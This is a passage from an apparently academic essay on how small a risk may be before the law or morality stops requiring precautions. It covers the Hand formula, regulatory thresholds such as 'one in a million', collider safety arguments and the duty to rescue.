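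A precaution that lowers the chance that everyone dies by one in a billion prevents about eight expected deaths, since just over eight billion people are alive. At the same value per life, that is worth about $110 million. Anyone who owed a duty of care and could take the precaution for even $100 million would be negligent to omit it. An agency that counted only the 340 million or so people in the United States would count a third of an expected death, worth about $4.7 million. Neither figure includes people not yet born. Including them could raise the loss without any obvious limit, and decision theorists worry about fanaticism in such cases.

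A court may still dismiss a risk as unforeseeable before it reaches the formula. In *Rosenquist v. Isthmian Steamship Co.* (1953), which Wright discusses, a seaman let go of his end of a 200-pound bundle and his workmate suffered a hernia. Judge Swan, on a panel that included Hand, cited *Carroll Towing* but called the chance of serious danger "substantially zero" and concluded that the seaman had no duty to guard against it. Swan never mentioned the burden of holding on. This is de minimis reasoning, applied to a modest injury. In 1931, writing about a crowded ship, Hand had said that the owners must rule out the chance of sinking "though remote", and that only the most extreme precautions could excuse them.

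### Whether the loss keeps growing

Eight expected road deaths and a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction are equal expected losses only if the loss grows in proportion to the number of people killed. At $13.7 million per death, the loss from eight billion deaths is about $110 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times annual world output. A sceptic could reasonably deny that any loss is worth that much.

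The result changes a lot if the loss has a ceiling. Suppose nothing can be worse than losing $110 trillion, about one year of world output. Then removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worth only $110,000, and nobody would have to spend $1 million on it. A precaution with the same effect that cost $10 would still be compulsory, so the ceiling sets a different probability cut-off for each level of cost rather than a single threshold.

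However, the sceptic's objection is weaker for small probabilities than for large ones. Officials derive the value of a statistical life from small changes in risk. At that rate, lowering everyone's chance of death by one in a billion is worth about 1.4 cents to each person, which people could easily pay. The rate fails for large changes. It would justify spending a hundred years of world output on a precaution that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, which is impossible. So $110 million may be a fair estimate of what a one-in-a-billion reduction is worth, even though $110 quadrillion is a bad estimate of what anyone could pay to avoid certain extinction.

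There is also a case for making the loss grow faster than the number of deaths. Markovits, in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence*, points out that the standard formula counts only the average loss, although precautions usually also change how widely the possible losses are spread. That spread makes people who dislike risk worse off. He therefore argues that a court using the formula will excuse people for omitting some precautions that were worth their cost.

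If eight billion people each run an independent one-in-a-billion risk of death, the expected number of deaths and each person's own risk are the same as if a single event had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing them all. Someone who cared only about their own survival would pay 1.4 cents to remove either danger. Someone who also wanted their children, or anybody at all, to outlive them would pay more to remove the single event. Some people's concern for victims grows more slowly than the number of victims, but a judge would find that hard to defend as a principle, because the eight-thousandth victim loses as much as the first.

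In *Gunnarson v. Robert Jacob* (1938), where he first stated the formula in words, Hand remarked that a possible harm may be so great that liability is absolute, whether or not anyone was negligent.

### Estimating one in a billion

Any estimate that a precaution lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a billion has to come from a model or somebody's judgment, because there are no past cases to count, as harbour insurers could count barges breaking loose. Hand doubted that people could estimate even ordinary probabilities. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), about a truck that skidded on ice, he wrote that the statistics a court would need "never are" available. He called attempts to quantify negligence "illusory", useful at most for drawing attention to whichever factor might decide the case. He didn't refer to the formula in any later negligence opinion.

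The Hand formula doesn't always require an exact estimate of how much a precaution lowers the probability of harm. If everyone's death counts as a $110 quadrillion loss, a $1 million precaution is worth taking whenever it lowers the probability by more than one in 110 billion. For a $1,000 precaution, the break-even point is one in 110 trillion. If the estimated reduction is more than a hundred times the break-even point, it can be too high by a factor of a hundred and the precaution is still worth taking. Claims of tiny reductions also have to be consistent with one another. If a million separate precautions each lowered the probability by one in a billion, together they would lower it by a tenth of a percentage point, so anyone who thinks the total probability is smaller than that must reject some of the claims.

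A more serious difficulty is knowing whether the precaution reduces the danger at all. Perry (2024) imagines a driver taking a bus from a train station to a hospital at fifty miles an hour. Slowing to thirty would cost the driver $50 and reduce the expected harm to pedestrians by $500, so on the usual reckoning it is negligent not to slow down. Perry argues that courts and scholars have mostly ignored the harm that precautions can do, either to the people they protect or to others. If the delay made patients late for treatment, at an expected cost of $600, the driver should stay at fifty. (The $600 is an invented figure.)

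With the bus, somebody could find out roughly how many patients are on board. But when the benefit is a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk, the person estimating it could easily overlook a side effect that raises the risk by the same amount and cancels the benefit. This is a good reason to distrust many estimates of minute probabilities, but it doesn't show that a small reduction would be worthless if somebody had good evidence for it.

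### Whether judges use the formula

Wright argues that the formula never described what courts do, even in Hand's own court. He found 331 negligence opinions from 1914 to 1961 by Hand or his cousin Augustus, who sat on the same court. Learned Hand mentioned the formula in eleven of his, all between 1938 and 1949. By Wright's account, he applied it in none of them, and no other judge on the court ever mentioned it.

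Wright's analysis of *Carroll Towing* damages the case for the Hand formula. Hand estimated none of the three variables, and his ruling would have cleared the owner if the bargee had any genuine excuse for his absence, however great the danger. Within two years the Second Circuit decided two very similar cases the other way. Hand joined the opinion in one, and a judge who had joined him in *Carroll Towing* wrote the other. Neither opinion contains any balancing of risks against costs.

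In Wright's view, judges protect rights by considering who is putting whom at risk and for whose benefit, rather than simply adding up everyone's gains and losses. A driver may not expose strangers to a substantial risk just because the driver gains more than they stand to lose, but judges admire a rescuer who runs a greater risk than the chance of success would justify. In *Gunnarson*, a gas explosion on a yacht killed the captain and injured his son, who had come aboard to help him. Hand held the yacht's owner negligent towards the captain but rejected the son's claim because the son was not there as an invited visitor. The same gas tank endangered both men, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. A defender of the formula could reply that the son lost because nobody owed him the duty owed to the captain, so the court had no reason to weigh anything.

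The formula's main defender is Richard Posner, a law professor who became a federal judge. In passages that Wright quotes, Posner maintained that Hand only made explicit "what had long been the implicit meaning of negligence". On this view, judges can follow the formula without multiplying anything. Posner and his co-author William Landes read *Carroll Towing* that way. They inferred that the risk was substantial because the harbour was busy and the days were short, and that the burden of staying must have been low because the bargee gave no good reason for being away.

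They also cite a 1902 Nebraska case in which a small child was hurt playing on a railway turntable. The court held that the railway should have locked the turntable, because a lock would barely have interfered with its use. The same court said that a landowner need not fill in a pond to protect children, because that burden would be out of proportion to the danger. Wright answers that the case was exceptional and that the court required only precautions that were very little trouble to the owner. He adds that courts rarely cite *Carroll Towing*. Up to July 2002, the federal appeals courts had cited it 57 times, and 25 of those citations came from Posner's court after he joined it.

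Wright's evidence convincingly shows that judges don't calculate, but it is less convincing on whether their decisions tend to match the results of a rough calculation. In *Barbarino v. Stanhope Steamship Co.* (1945), one of the eleven opinions, a ship's boom fell while men were loading cargo. Witnesses said that this was very uncommon or that they had never heard of it. Hand refused to excuse the failure to warn the men, because a warning would have taken a few seconds and a falling boom would kill or gravely injure them. He sent the case back for a new trial because the evidence on this point was thin. He used no figures, but he let a grave injury and a trivial burden outweigh a very low probability, which is consistent with the formula. Someone who thought in terms of rights would surely have warned the men too. Cases where the precaution takes almost no effort therefore can't settle the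 argument between Wright and Posner, though they suggest that both would want the homeowner to spend ten seconds on the bracket.

Gilles finds more balancing in England than Wright finds in America. English judges began balancing in the 1930s and 1940s, at first mainly in cases under safety statutes for mines and factories, and now do so routinely when workers sue employers. In a typical judgment, the court holds that the employer should have taken a precaution because the injury would have been very serious, though the risk was small, and the precaution would have cost a significant but not exorbitant amount without disrupting the work. Gilles notes that judgments with the opposite result read almost identically. English judges do weigh probability against burden, as Posner would expect, but so loosely that we could hardly infer from their decisions how they would weigh a one-in-a-billion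 chance.

### Gross disproportion

The safety statutes that Gilles describes required employers to take "reasonably practicable" precautions. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when an unsupported part of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith explained that the mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner could escape liability only by showing that the two were grossly disproportionate and that the risk was insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. The Coal Board failed to show this and lost.

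We can write his rule as a weighted version of the marginal Hand formula. An employer may omit a precaution only if

*B* > *k* × (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*,

where *k* is a number greater than one. Setting *k* at one gives the ordinary formula. Asquith named no value, but suppose that a sacrifice has to be ten times the benefit before the disproportion is gross. The homeowner's repair would then be compulsory at any cost up to $137, which easily covers an hour on a ladder, and the limit for the one-in-a-billion precaution would rise from $110 million to $1.1 billion.

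The weight favours the people at risk at every probability, but it doesn't create a probability below which an employer can stop weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to remove it. Asquith's "insignificant" describes the risk in relation to that sacrifice, so a tiny risk can still be significant if removing it requires almost no sacrifice. Wright reads the disproportionate-cost test as excusing a defendant only when the cost of a precaution would be prohibitive, and he doesn't accept that this is balancing. Gilles treats the test as a form of balancing, and suspects that the choice between the weighted and unweighted versions makes little practical difference in most cases.

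## One in a million and other numerical thresholds in regulation

Judges have not put a number on the risks that people may ignore, but several regulators, which deal with thousands of chemicals and industrial sites, have. In 2007 Adler listed the main American examples, which come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The British figures are from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published in 2001.

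| Rule | What it measures | Line | Below the line | Above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, toxic air pollutants | Added lifetime cancer risk to the most exposed person | 1 in a million | No need to consider a tighter standard | EPA considers a tighter standard |
| EPA, abandoned waste sites | Added lifetime cancer risk at the highest reasonable exposure | 1 in a million | No clean-up required | EPA may require a clean-up |
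| FDA, food additives outside the Delaney Clause | Added lifetime cancer risk to a heavy consumer (90th percentile) | 1 in a million | FDA can license the additive | FDA restricts it until the risk is below the line |
| OSHA, workplace carcinogens | Added lifetime cancer risk to someone exposed for a whole career | About 1 in 1,000 | No regulation if the risk is well below the line | OSHA may regulate |
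| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reactors | Yearly risk of prompt death in an accident, for an average person nearby | 1 in 2 million | Meets the safety goal | Misses the safety goal |
| HSE, lower line | Yearly risk of death to one person | 1 in a million | "Broadly acceptable": good practice is enough | Tolerable only if the operator has done all that is reasonably practicable |
| HSE, upper line | Yearly risk of death to one person | 1 in 1,000 for workers, 1 in 10,000 for the public | Tolerable on the same condition | Intolerable: reduce the risk almost whatever the cost |

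These thresholds all apply to individual risk, but over different periods. An annual risk of one in a million adds up to about 70 in a million over a 70-year life, so HSE's lower threshold allows roughly seventy times as much risk as the EPA's. OSHA's threshold of one in a thousand over a 45-year career is about 22 in a million a year, which falls in HSE's middle band.

The thresholds also have different effects. For air pollutants, exceeding the threshold only requires the EPA to consider a stricter standard. For waste sites, a risk below the threshold requires no further action, which is much closer to a duty that lapses.

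HSE's lower line falls somewhere between the two. HSE developed its bands after Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, explains how the bands work. In the middle band, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, the test from *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The guidance assumes that an operator may have to spend at least as much as the benefit is worth near the lower line, and mentions a suggested maximum of ten times the benefit for the highest risks. It puts the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million, in 2008 prices. In the bottom band, an operator who already follows good practice need not spend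 more.

A cutoff at one in a million creates a jump in what an operator should be willing to spend on safety. Suppose a plant exposes each of its 10,000 neighbours to a 1.1 in a million risk of death a year, and a new valve would remove that risk. The valve would prevent 0.011 expected deaths a year, worth about £18,000, and the operator should be willing to pay at least that much a year for it. If the risk were 0.9 in a million, the valve would still be worth about £15,000 a year, but the operator could refuse to pay for it.

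HSE softened the jump in two ways. Operators in the bottom band should at least consider measures that are "obvious and cheap", so the guidance doesn't clearly excuse them from a precaution as small as spending ten seconds on a loose bracket. HSE also looked at societal risk, the relationship between how often accidents happen and how many people they affect, before it accepted good practice as enough. But the guidance says its policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were a concern only because of the numbers involved. In December 2025 HSE was still presenting the 2001 framework to its inspectors.

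### One in a million across a country

About 340 million people live in the United States. If a chemical gave each of them a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer, the expected number of deaths would be

340,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 340.

The 340 deaths would be spread over a lifetime, at about five a year. At $13.7 million per death, preventing all of them is worth about $4.7 billion, although nobody's individual risk exceeds the threshold.

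A chemical just under the EPA's threshold would usually cause far fewer deaths than the threshold multiplied by the population, because the EPA measures the risk to the most exposed person, most people are exposed to less, and some cancers are curable. But people encounter many chemicals, and a threshold applied to each one separately doesn't limit the total risk.

### One in a thousand at work

OSHA's figure comes from a case about benzene, which causes leukaemia. OSHA's policy was that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and that limits should be as low as feasible, so it cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980. Justice Stevens, whose opinion won a majority only in part, reasoned that Congress had wanted workplaces free of significant risks, not all risks. He noted that thousands of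 workplace substances were known or suspected carcinogens, and that OSHA's theory would have let it impose enormous costs for little discernible benefit. OSHA therefore had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

Stevens refused to say how large a significant risk was, calling the requirement "not a mathematical straitjacket", but he gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant. Given a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly inhaling petrol vapour would be fatal, a reasonable person "might well consider the risk significant".

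One in a thousand was thus an example of a risk large enough to act on, not the minimum. OSHA nevertheless came to use it as a benchmark and, by Adler's account, does not regulate workplace carcinogens if the risk is substantially lower.

Stevens's examples also cover different periods. The risk analysts Adam Finkel and Branden Johnson point out that eight drinks a day for 70 years, at one in a billion each, add up to a lifetime risk of about one in 5,000. That is about a fifth of the risk he thought a reasonable person might act on. They suspect he meant a one-in-a-billion lifetime risk and explained it badly.

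Even the industry's evidence suggested a risk close to the one-in-a-thousand mark. An industry witness estimated that existing benzene levels would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000. Stevens objected that OSHA had never found whether this risk was significant, but he did not hold that it was insignificant.

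### Two dyes

The Delaney Clause, which appears in several American food and cosmetics laws, is much stricter. The version for colourings forbids the FDA from approving any dye that it has found "to induce cancer in man or animal". In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for use in cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk to people as at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk", and claimed an inherent power to make exceptions for any lifetime risk below one in a million.

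The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) the D.C. Circuit agreed with the FDA about the size of the risks. A person would run a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer by eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin (a mould toxin) every 250 days, or by spending 17 hours a year in Denver, where there is more cosmic radiation, instead of Washington. The risk from the red dye was one-ninth as large. The case would have qualified for a de minimis exception if the law had allowed one.

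The court still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". Congress had told the agency to weigh several factors for other hazards, but for carcinogens it had written a simple rule that a finding of cancer leads to a ban. The House committee had heard witnesses ask for discretion over minute amounts and had refused it. The usual defence of de minimis rules, that they save officials' time, did not help the FDA either, because the exception created extra work. The agency had to do the animal tests and then a risk assessment before it could call the risks trivial.

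The court also suggested why Congress might have wanted an absolute rule. Several members thought colourings had no real value "except so-called eye appeal", as the bill's namesake, James Delaney, put it. If people lose almost nothing from a ban, even a tiny risk is enough to justify it, much as Lord Reid reasoned about oil in Sydney Harbour. But the judges noticed that the ban could make cosmetics more dangerous. A company that couldn't use a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to a poisonous one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other harm, which the law allowed.

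The two dyes also show that an individual-risk threshold can obscure large differences in total expected harm. If all 340 million Americans used one of the dyes for life, the expected number of cancers would be at most 0.02 for the orange dye and 38 for the red. Both risks were far enough below one in a million for the FDA to treat them alike, even though preventing 38 cancers might be worth some trouble and preventing 0.02 almost certainly isn't.

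The industry asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The Justice Department opposed the request in its brief, *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988), and the ruling stood. The *Memorandum Opinion for the Assistant Administrator and General Counsel* (1995), a government legal opinion, was similarly strict about another part of the Delaney legislation. It concluded that the FDA could not treat meat as containing "no residue" of a carcinogen when a test detected some, even if the amount was below the agency's level for significant risk.

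In 1996, after another appeals court had read the food version of the clause strictly in *Les v. Reilly*, a case about pesticides, Congress replaced the ban on pesticide residues with a requirement of "reasonable certainty" that they would do no harm. Congress left the rule for colourings in place. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines because the dye had caused cancer in male rats, though the agency said the mechanism doesn't occur in humans. Red No. 3 had been one of the three dyes still awaiting a final decision when the court ruled in 1987.

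### What laypeople would ignore

Finkel and Johnson thought that officials and scholars had debated for decades which risks are too small to matter without carefully asking the public. In 2023 they published two surveys covering 1,350 laypeople. One group answered questions about risk, and a separate group answered parallel questions about the cost of regulation.

The risk group considered a single consumer product with moderate benefits that exposed people involuntarily to a small extra chance of premature death over a lifetime. To make the death vivid, the survey showed a doctor breaking bad news to the respondent, addressed by an alias. Respondents then gave the probability below which they "would not spend a moment thinking about" the risk, and the probability above which they would strongly object, on ethical grounds, to ever having to face it. The survey included a warning that naming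 a tiny probability as intolerable amounted to asking for a ban.

The central answers were one in 770,000 for a negligible risk and one in 570 for an intolerable one. A negligible cost was $25 a year and an intolerable one $775. The negligible risk is close to the regulators' one in a million, and the intolerable risk is not far from OSHA's one in a thousand.

Finkel and Johnson report that answers varied significantly among respondents. They ran the survey in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, and a few people used the disease's death rate as a guide. Others reasoned from their chance of winning a lottery. One person called a one in 35 risk intolerable because it was the chance of "being called on in class when you don't know the answer". A response to their article, *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* (2024), praised the approach but raised questions about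 respondents' grasp of numbers, the context of each risk, and chemicals that do more harm in combination. The last is a real gap in the survey, since respondents judged one product at a time.

It is also unclear how the lower figure bears on duties, because the question was about attention. People could decline to think about a one-in-770,000 risk and still expect a company to remove it for a dollar. The survey's own figures suggest that they should. At $13.7 million per death, removing that risk is worth about $18 to each person, or 25 cents a year over 70 years. People said they wouldn't notice a cost of $25 a year, which is a hundred times greater. If everyone paid that much, they could buy far more safety than they would get from removing one such risk.

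### Burning the atmosphere

The risks so far are ones that many people run separately, and scientists can estimate them from animal tests or past deaths. A single event that kills everyone has no record of that kind, and individual-risk lines handle it badly. Suppose a machine has a one-in-10-million chance each year of destroying the Earth. Each person's yearly risk is one in 10 million, ten times below HSE's lower line. Yet the expected number of deaths is about 800 a year. (HSE's separate attention to societal risk would presumably catch this case.)

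In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, in a reaction that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this couldn't happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They found that heated air would always lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. But they added that further work was highly desirable, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

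According to the writer Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people then alive, that amounts to about 6,900 expected deaths. Bethe rejected the idea of a figure because he thought ignition was impossible. However, an argument that something is impossible can be wrong. In 1954, weapons designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first bombs, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons for a test called Castle Bravo. The yield was 15 megatons because their model had left out reactions involving lithium-7. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

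### When the calculation may be wrong

Castle Bravo is one of the examples that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use to argue that nobody should take a very small calculated probability at face value. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

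P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

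One in a thousand is a fair or even optimistic estimate of how often scientists make serious mistakes. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. A scientific mistake may lie in the arithmetic, the model or the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, far too low, because nobody then knew about radioactive heating.

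Their main test case is the particle collider. Some people feared that collisions might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter, trigger a collapse of the vacuum, or produce a black hole that swallowed the planet. The standard reassurance is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, many at higher energies, without destroying the Moon or stars. Before the RHIC collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz used a version of this argument to put the chance of a strange-matter disaster below two in a billion per year of operation.

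Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. The safety case did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion a year, but RHIC had by then been running for five years on the flawed argument.

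The safety review for the Large Hadron Collider was better. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments. First, several physical theories imply that any black hole would evaporate at once. Second, a black hole that didn't evaporate probably could not shed its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar charged black holes without destroying the Earth. Third, if it did shed its charge, either it would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth, or similar black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If one argument fails, the next may hold, so the chance that all three fail is much smaller than the chance that any one of them does.

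Giddings and Mangano gave no probability that the collider would destroy the Earth, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put it at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the whole safety case is flawed, and one in a million that the collider destroys the Earth if it is, the overall risk is one in 10 billion, or 10³⁰ times his figure. No one could plausibly be confident enough in an argument to justify 10⁻⁴⁰.

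But it is much harder to conclude from this that the LHC was too dangerous. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume so low a chance without a substantive argument.

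The weakest step is estimating the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof that a bridge will stand does not make the bridge likely to fall, and many mistakes in scientific papers leave the conclusion intact. If we count every minor slip as a flaw, the chance of a flaw goes up, but the chance of disaster given a flaw goes down. Someone who put the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a million, rather than one in a thousand, would put the expected number of deaths from the LHC below one. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what the figure should be. Their case for more independent checking is strong, but the case against switching on the LHC depends on this figure.

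They also answer several objections. One is that extra uncertainty could lower a probability as easily as raise it. That is true of a 40% risk, but a one-in-a-billion risk can't fall much further, so doubt about it almost always raises the estimate. Another is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that nobody has a plausible mechanism for this, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world and the two risks cancel. The last objection is that their own argument might be flawed. They calculate that even if there is a 90% chance that it is, a reported risk of one in a billion should be raised to about one in 10 million.

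The pencil reply also applies to precautions, because doubt about a calculation is not by itself a reason to think that a particular precaution will help rather than harm.

By this argument, very low thresholds are nearly useless for risks that scientists know only through a calculation. If a regulator let people ignore any catastrophe less likely than one in a billion, scientists could rarely establish that a risk qualified, however low their estimate. This is less of a problem for higher thresholds. Suppose there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the scientists had badly misjudged Orange No. 17, and that the true cancer risk in that case was one in 10,000. The overall risk would be about one in 10 million, which is nearly 2,000 times their estimate but still only a tenth of the FDA's threshold.

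## How likely a harm must be to trigger a duty of rescue

Negligence law and safety regulation mostly apply to people who create risks. The neighbour who notices the loose bracket from the pavement did not create the risk, so if he owes the pedestrian an hour of his time, he owes it as a rescuer. Philosophers usually approach the duty to rescue through a much easier case, which Peter Singer introduced in 1972. A passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can pull the child out, though he will muddy his clothes. Almost everyone agrees that he must save the child.

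The pond case hides two probabilities. Let *d* be the probability that a person will die if nobody helps, and *s* the probability that an attempt would save them if they are in danger. Provided the attempt can't make things worse, it lowers the probability of death by

*d* × *s*,

which is Adler's incremental probability. In the pond, *d* and *s* are both close to one, so our reaction to the case doesn't tell us what would happen to the duty if either of them fell.

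### A hoax call and a short rope

Suppose a sailor hears a distress call on her radio, and answering it means a half-hour detour. If half of all such calls were hoaxes, few people would excuse her for sailing on. If nine in ten were hoaxes, she would be giving up half an hour for a one-in-ten chance of saving a life, and most people would probably still expect her to go. If 999 in 1,000 were hoaxes, staying on course would start to seem reasonable, but she should still pass the message to the coastguard, which takes a few seconds.

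A rescue can be unlikely to succeed even when the danger is certain. In a 1908 lecture, which Heyman recalls in *Foundations of the Duty to Rescue*, the legal scholar James Barr Ames imagined someone crossing a bridge, with a rope nearby, when a man falls into the water and cries for help. Suppose the rope is so short that only one throw in a hundred would reach him. Throwing it takes only a moment, so a bystander who left it on the ground because it would probably fall short would seem callous.

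Answering a distress call that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being genuine lowers the probability of death by the same amount as throwing a rope that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of reaching a drowning man. Many people would feel more strongly about the rope, perhaps because the bystander can see somebody who needs him, whereas a sailor who ignores the call has probably let nobody down. But the sailor can't tell whether the call is genuine, and a genuine caller needs her as badly as the man in the river needs the rope. A better reason for treating the cases differently is that the sailor can often find out more before she changes course. Her first duty may be to radio back and ask for a position, whereas the bystander can only find out whether the rope will reach by throwing it.

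An article in The Philosophers' Magazine describes a rescue in deep, rough water, where the swimmer would have a one-in-ten chance of saving the child and a one-in-five chance of surviving. According to the article, an ordinary bystander has a good excuse for staying on the shore, though a lifeguard might not. The excuse comes from the danger to the swimmer, because if the swimmer risked only wet shoes, a one-in-ten chance of saving the child would be more than enough to create a duty to try.

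### Near-certain harm and direct encounters

Some accounts of rescue are more restrictive. The bioethicists Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, describe rescue as averting "threats of near-certain, serious harm". If the duty required near-certainty, the sailor could ignore the call as soon as she had a fair doubt about it.

However, when Rulli and Millum state the duty itself, they require only that the harm be serious and the burden of preventing it minimal, and they do not mention probability. They also count the duty to warn as a duty of rescue. Psychiatrists must warn people threatened by a dangerous patient, and doctors must tell relatives about genetic risks if something can be done about them. Many of those people would never have come to harm even without a warning. "Near-certain" therefore seems to describe the typical rescue rather than the lowest probability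 of harm that can trigger the duty.

Rulli and Millum worry more about how many rescues the duty would require. Researchers in sub-Saharan Africa who are studying an unrelated condition may have a duty to give cheap drugs to a participant with cerebral malaria, but they could treat many other people nearby just as cheaply, and people who have never been to Africa could send money. Limiting the duty to cases of near-certain harm wouldn't solve this problem, because a child with untreated cerebral malaria is in about as much danger as a child drowning in a pond.

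In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, the political theorist David Miller argues instead that the duty arises when a rescuer directly encounters someone in imminent danger. The victim then has a right to be helped, and a third party may use reasonable force to make the rescuer act, for instance by threatening to throw a strong swimmer's expensive camera into the sea. People who could help from far away always have a reason to do so, but normally not a duty of rescue.

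Miller thinks being close matters only because of three things that usually come with it. The victim depends on this rescuer in particular, because only someone nearby can notice the danger and act in time. The two people confront each other, often exchanging words or looks. And the victim has entered the space around the rescuer's body, which people claim some control over and should therefore accept some responsibility for. He allows that a drone operator who spots someone in danger through a remote camera might also have a duty to rescue them.

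None of these features depends on a high probability of harm. Miller describes a man on a beach who is alarmed to see a bather thrashing about. The lifeguard insists on finishing his lunch, so the man swims out himself. Miller thinks he has a duty to do so, even though the bather might only be splashing about. Miller also denies that we should save the person in front of us because that rescue is more certain to work. He imagines a passer-by hurrying to catch the weekly plane to a famine, where he will direct the relief. Miller thinks we believe the passer-by must stop for a drowning child even if he would certainly save more lives by catching the plane.

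Miller gives one reason for limiting the duty that could also support a probability threshold. If people had to prevent every serious harm they could prevent with little sacrifice, they might have little freedom left. We rarely find ourselves next to someone who needs rescuing, so a duty limited to those cases leaves us free most of the time. A probability threshold could have the same effect, because we rarely meet people who are almost certain to die without our help, but we constantly pass people who have a one-in-a-million chance of dying.

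A limit on total sacrifice would protect freedom more directly than a probability threshold. Someone who had to rescue a drowning child every morning would have a very demanding life, and a threshold would not help because each danger would be certain. Someone who could remove a hundred one-in-a-million risks a year by saying a word to each person would hardly notice the burden.

*Rescue and the Duty to Aid* distinguishes rescue from other help more subtly. On this account, rescue requires one particular act, while the duty to help the needy requires people to adopt helping as an aim and lets them choose how. Small risks usually fall under the second duty because there are too many for anyone to deal with them all. But this depends on how many similar risks there are, not on how small each one is. If a stranger's scarf is trailing near her bicycle wheel, there is one obvious thing to do,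 however unlikely an accident may be.

### One cent for one in a million

If the duty doesn't end at a particular probability, it may still become weaker as the probability falls. On the scaling view, the cost that a duty can require shrinks in proportion to the probability of preventing the harm. If *C* is the most that someone must give up for a rescue that is sure to work, then they must give up at most

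*d* × *s* × *C*

for a rescue that might not be needed or might fail. If *C* is $10,000, a one-in-a-million chance of saving a life can require one cent.

*How Much for the Child?* (2012) calls *C* the "required cost" and notes that its size is controversial. Many bioethicists set it low, but Rulli and Millum point to a case in which a man can save a child on a railway line only by pushing his expensive sports car in front of the train, and many people think he must. Miller says only that the cost must be significantly less than the harm to the victim. The table shows the most a rescuer must pay if *C* is the price of a spoiled suit ($200), the $10,000 above, or the price of a sports car ($100,000).

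| Chance that the attempt saves a life | Suit | $10,000 | Sports car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $200 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $2 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 cents | $1 | $10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.02 cents | 1 cent | 10 cents |

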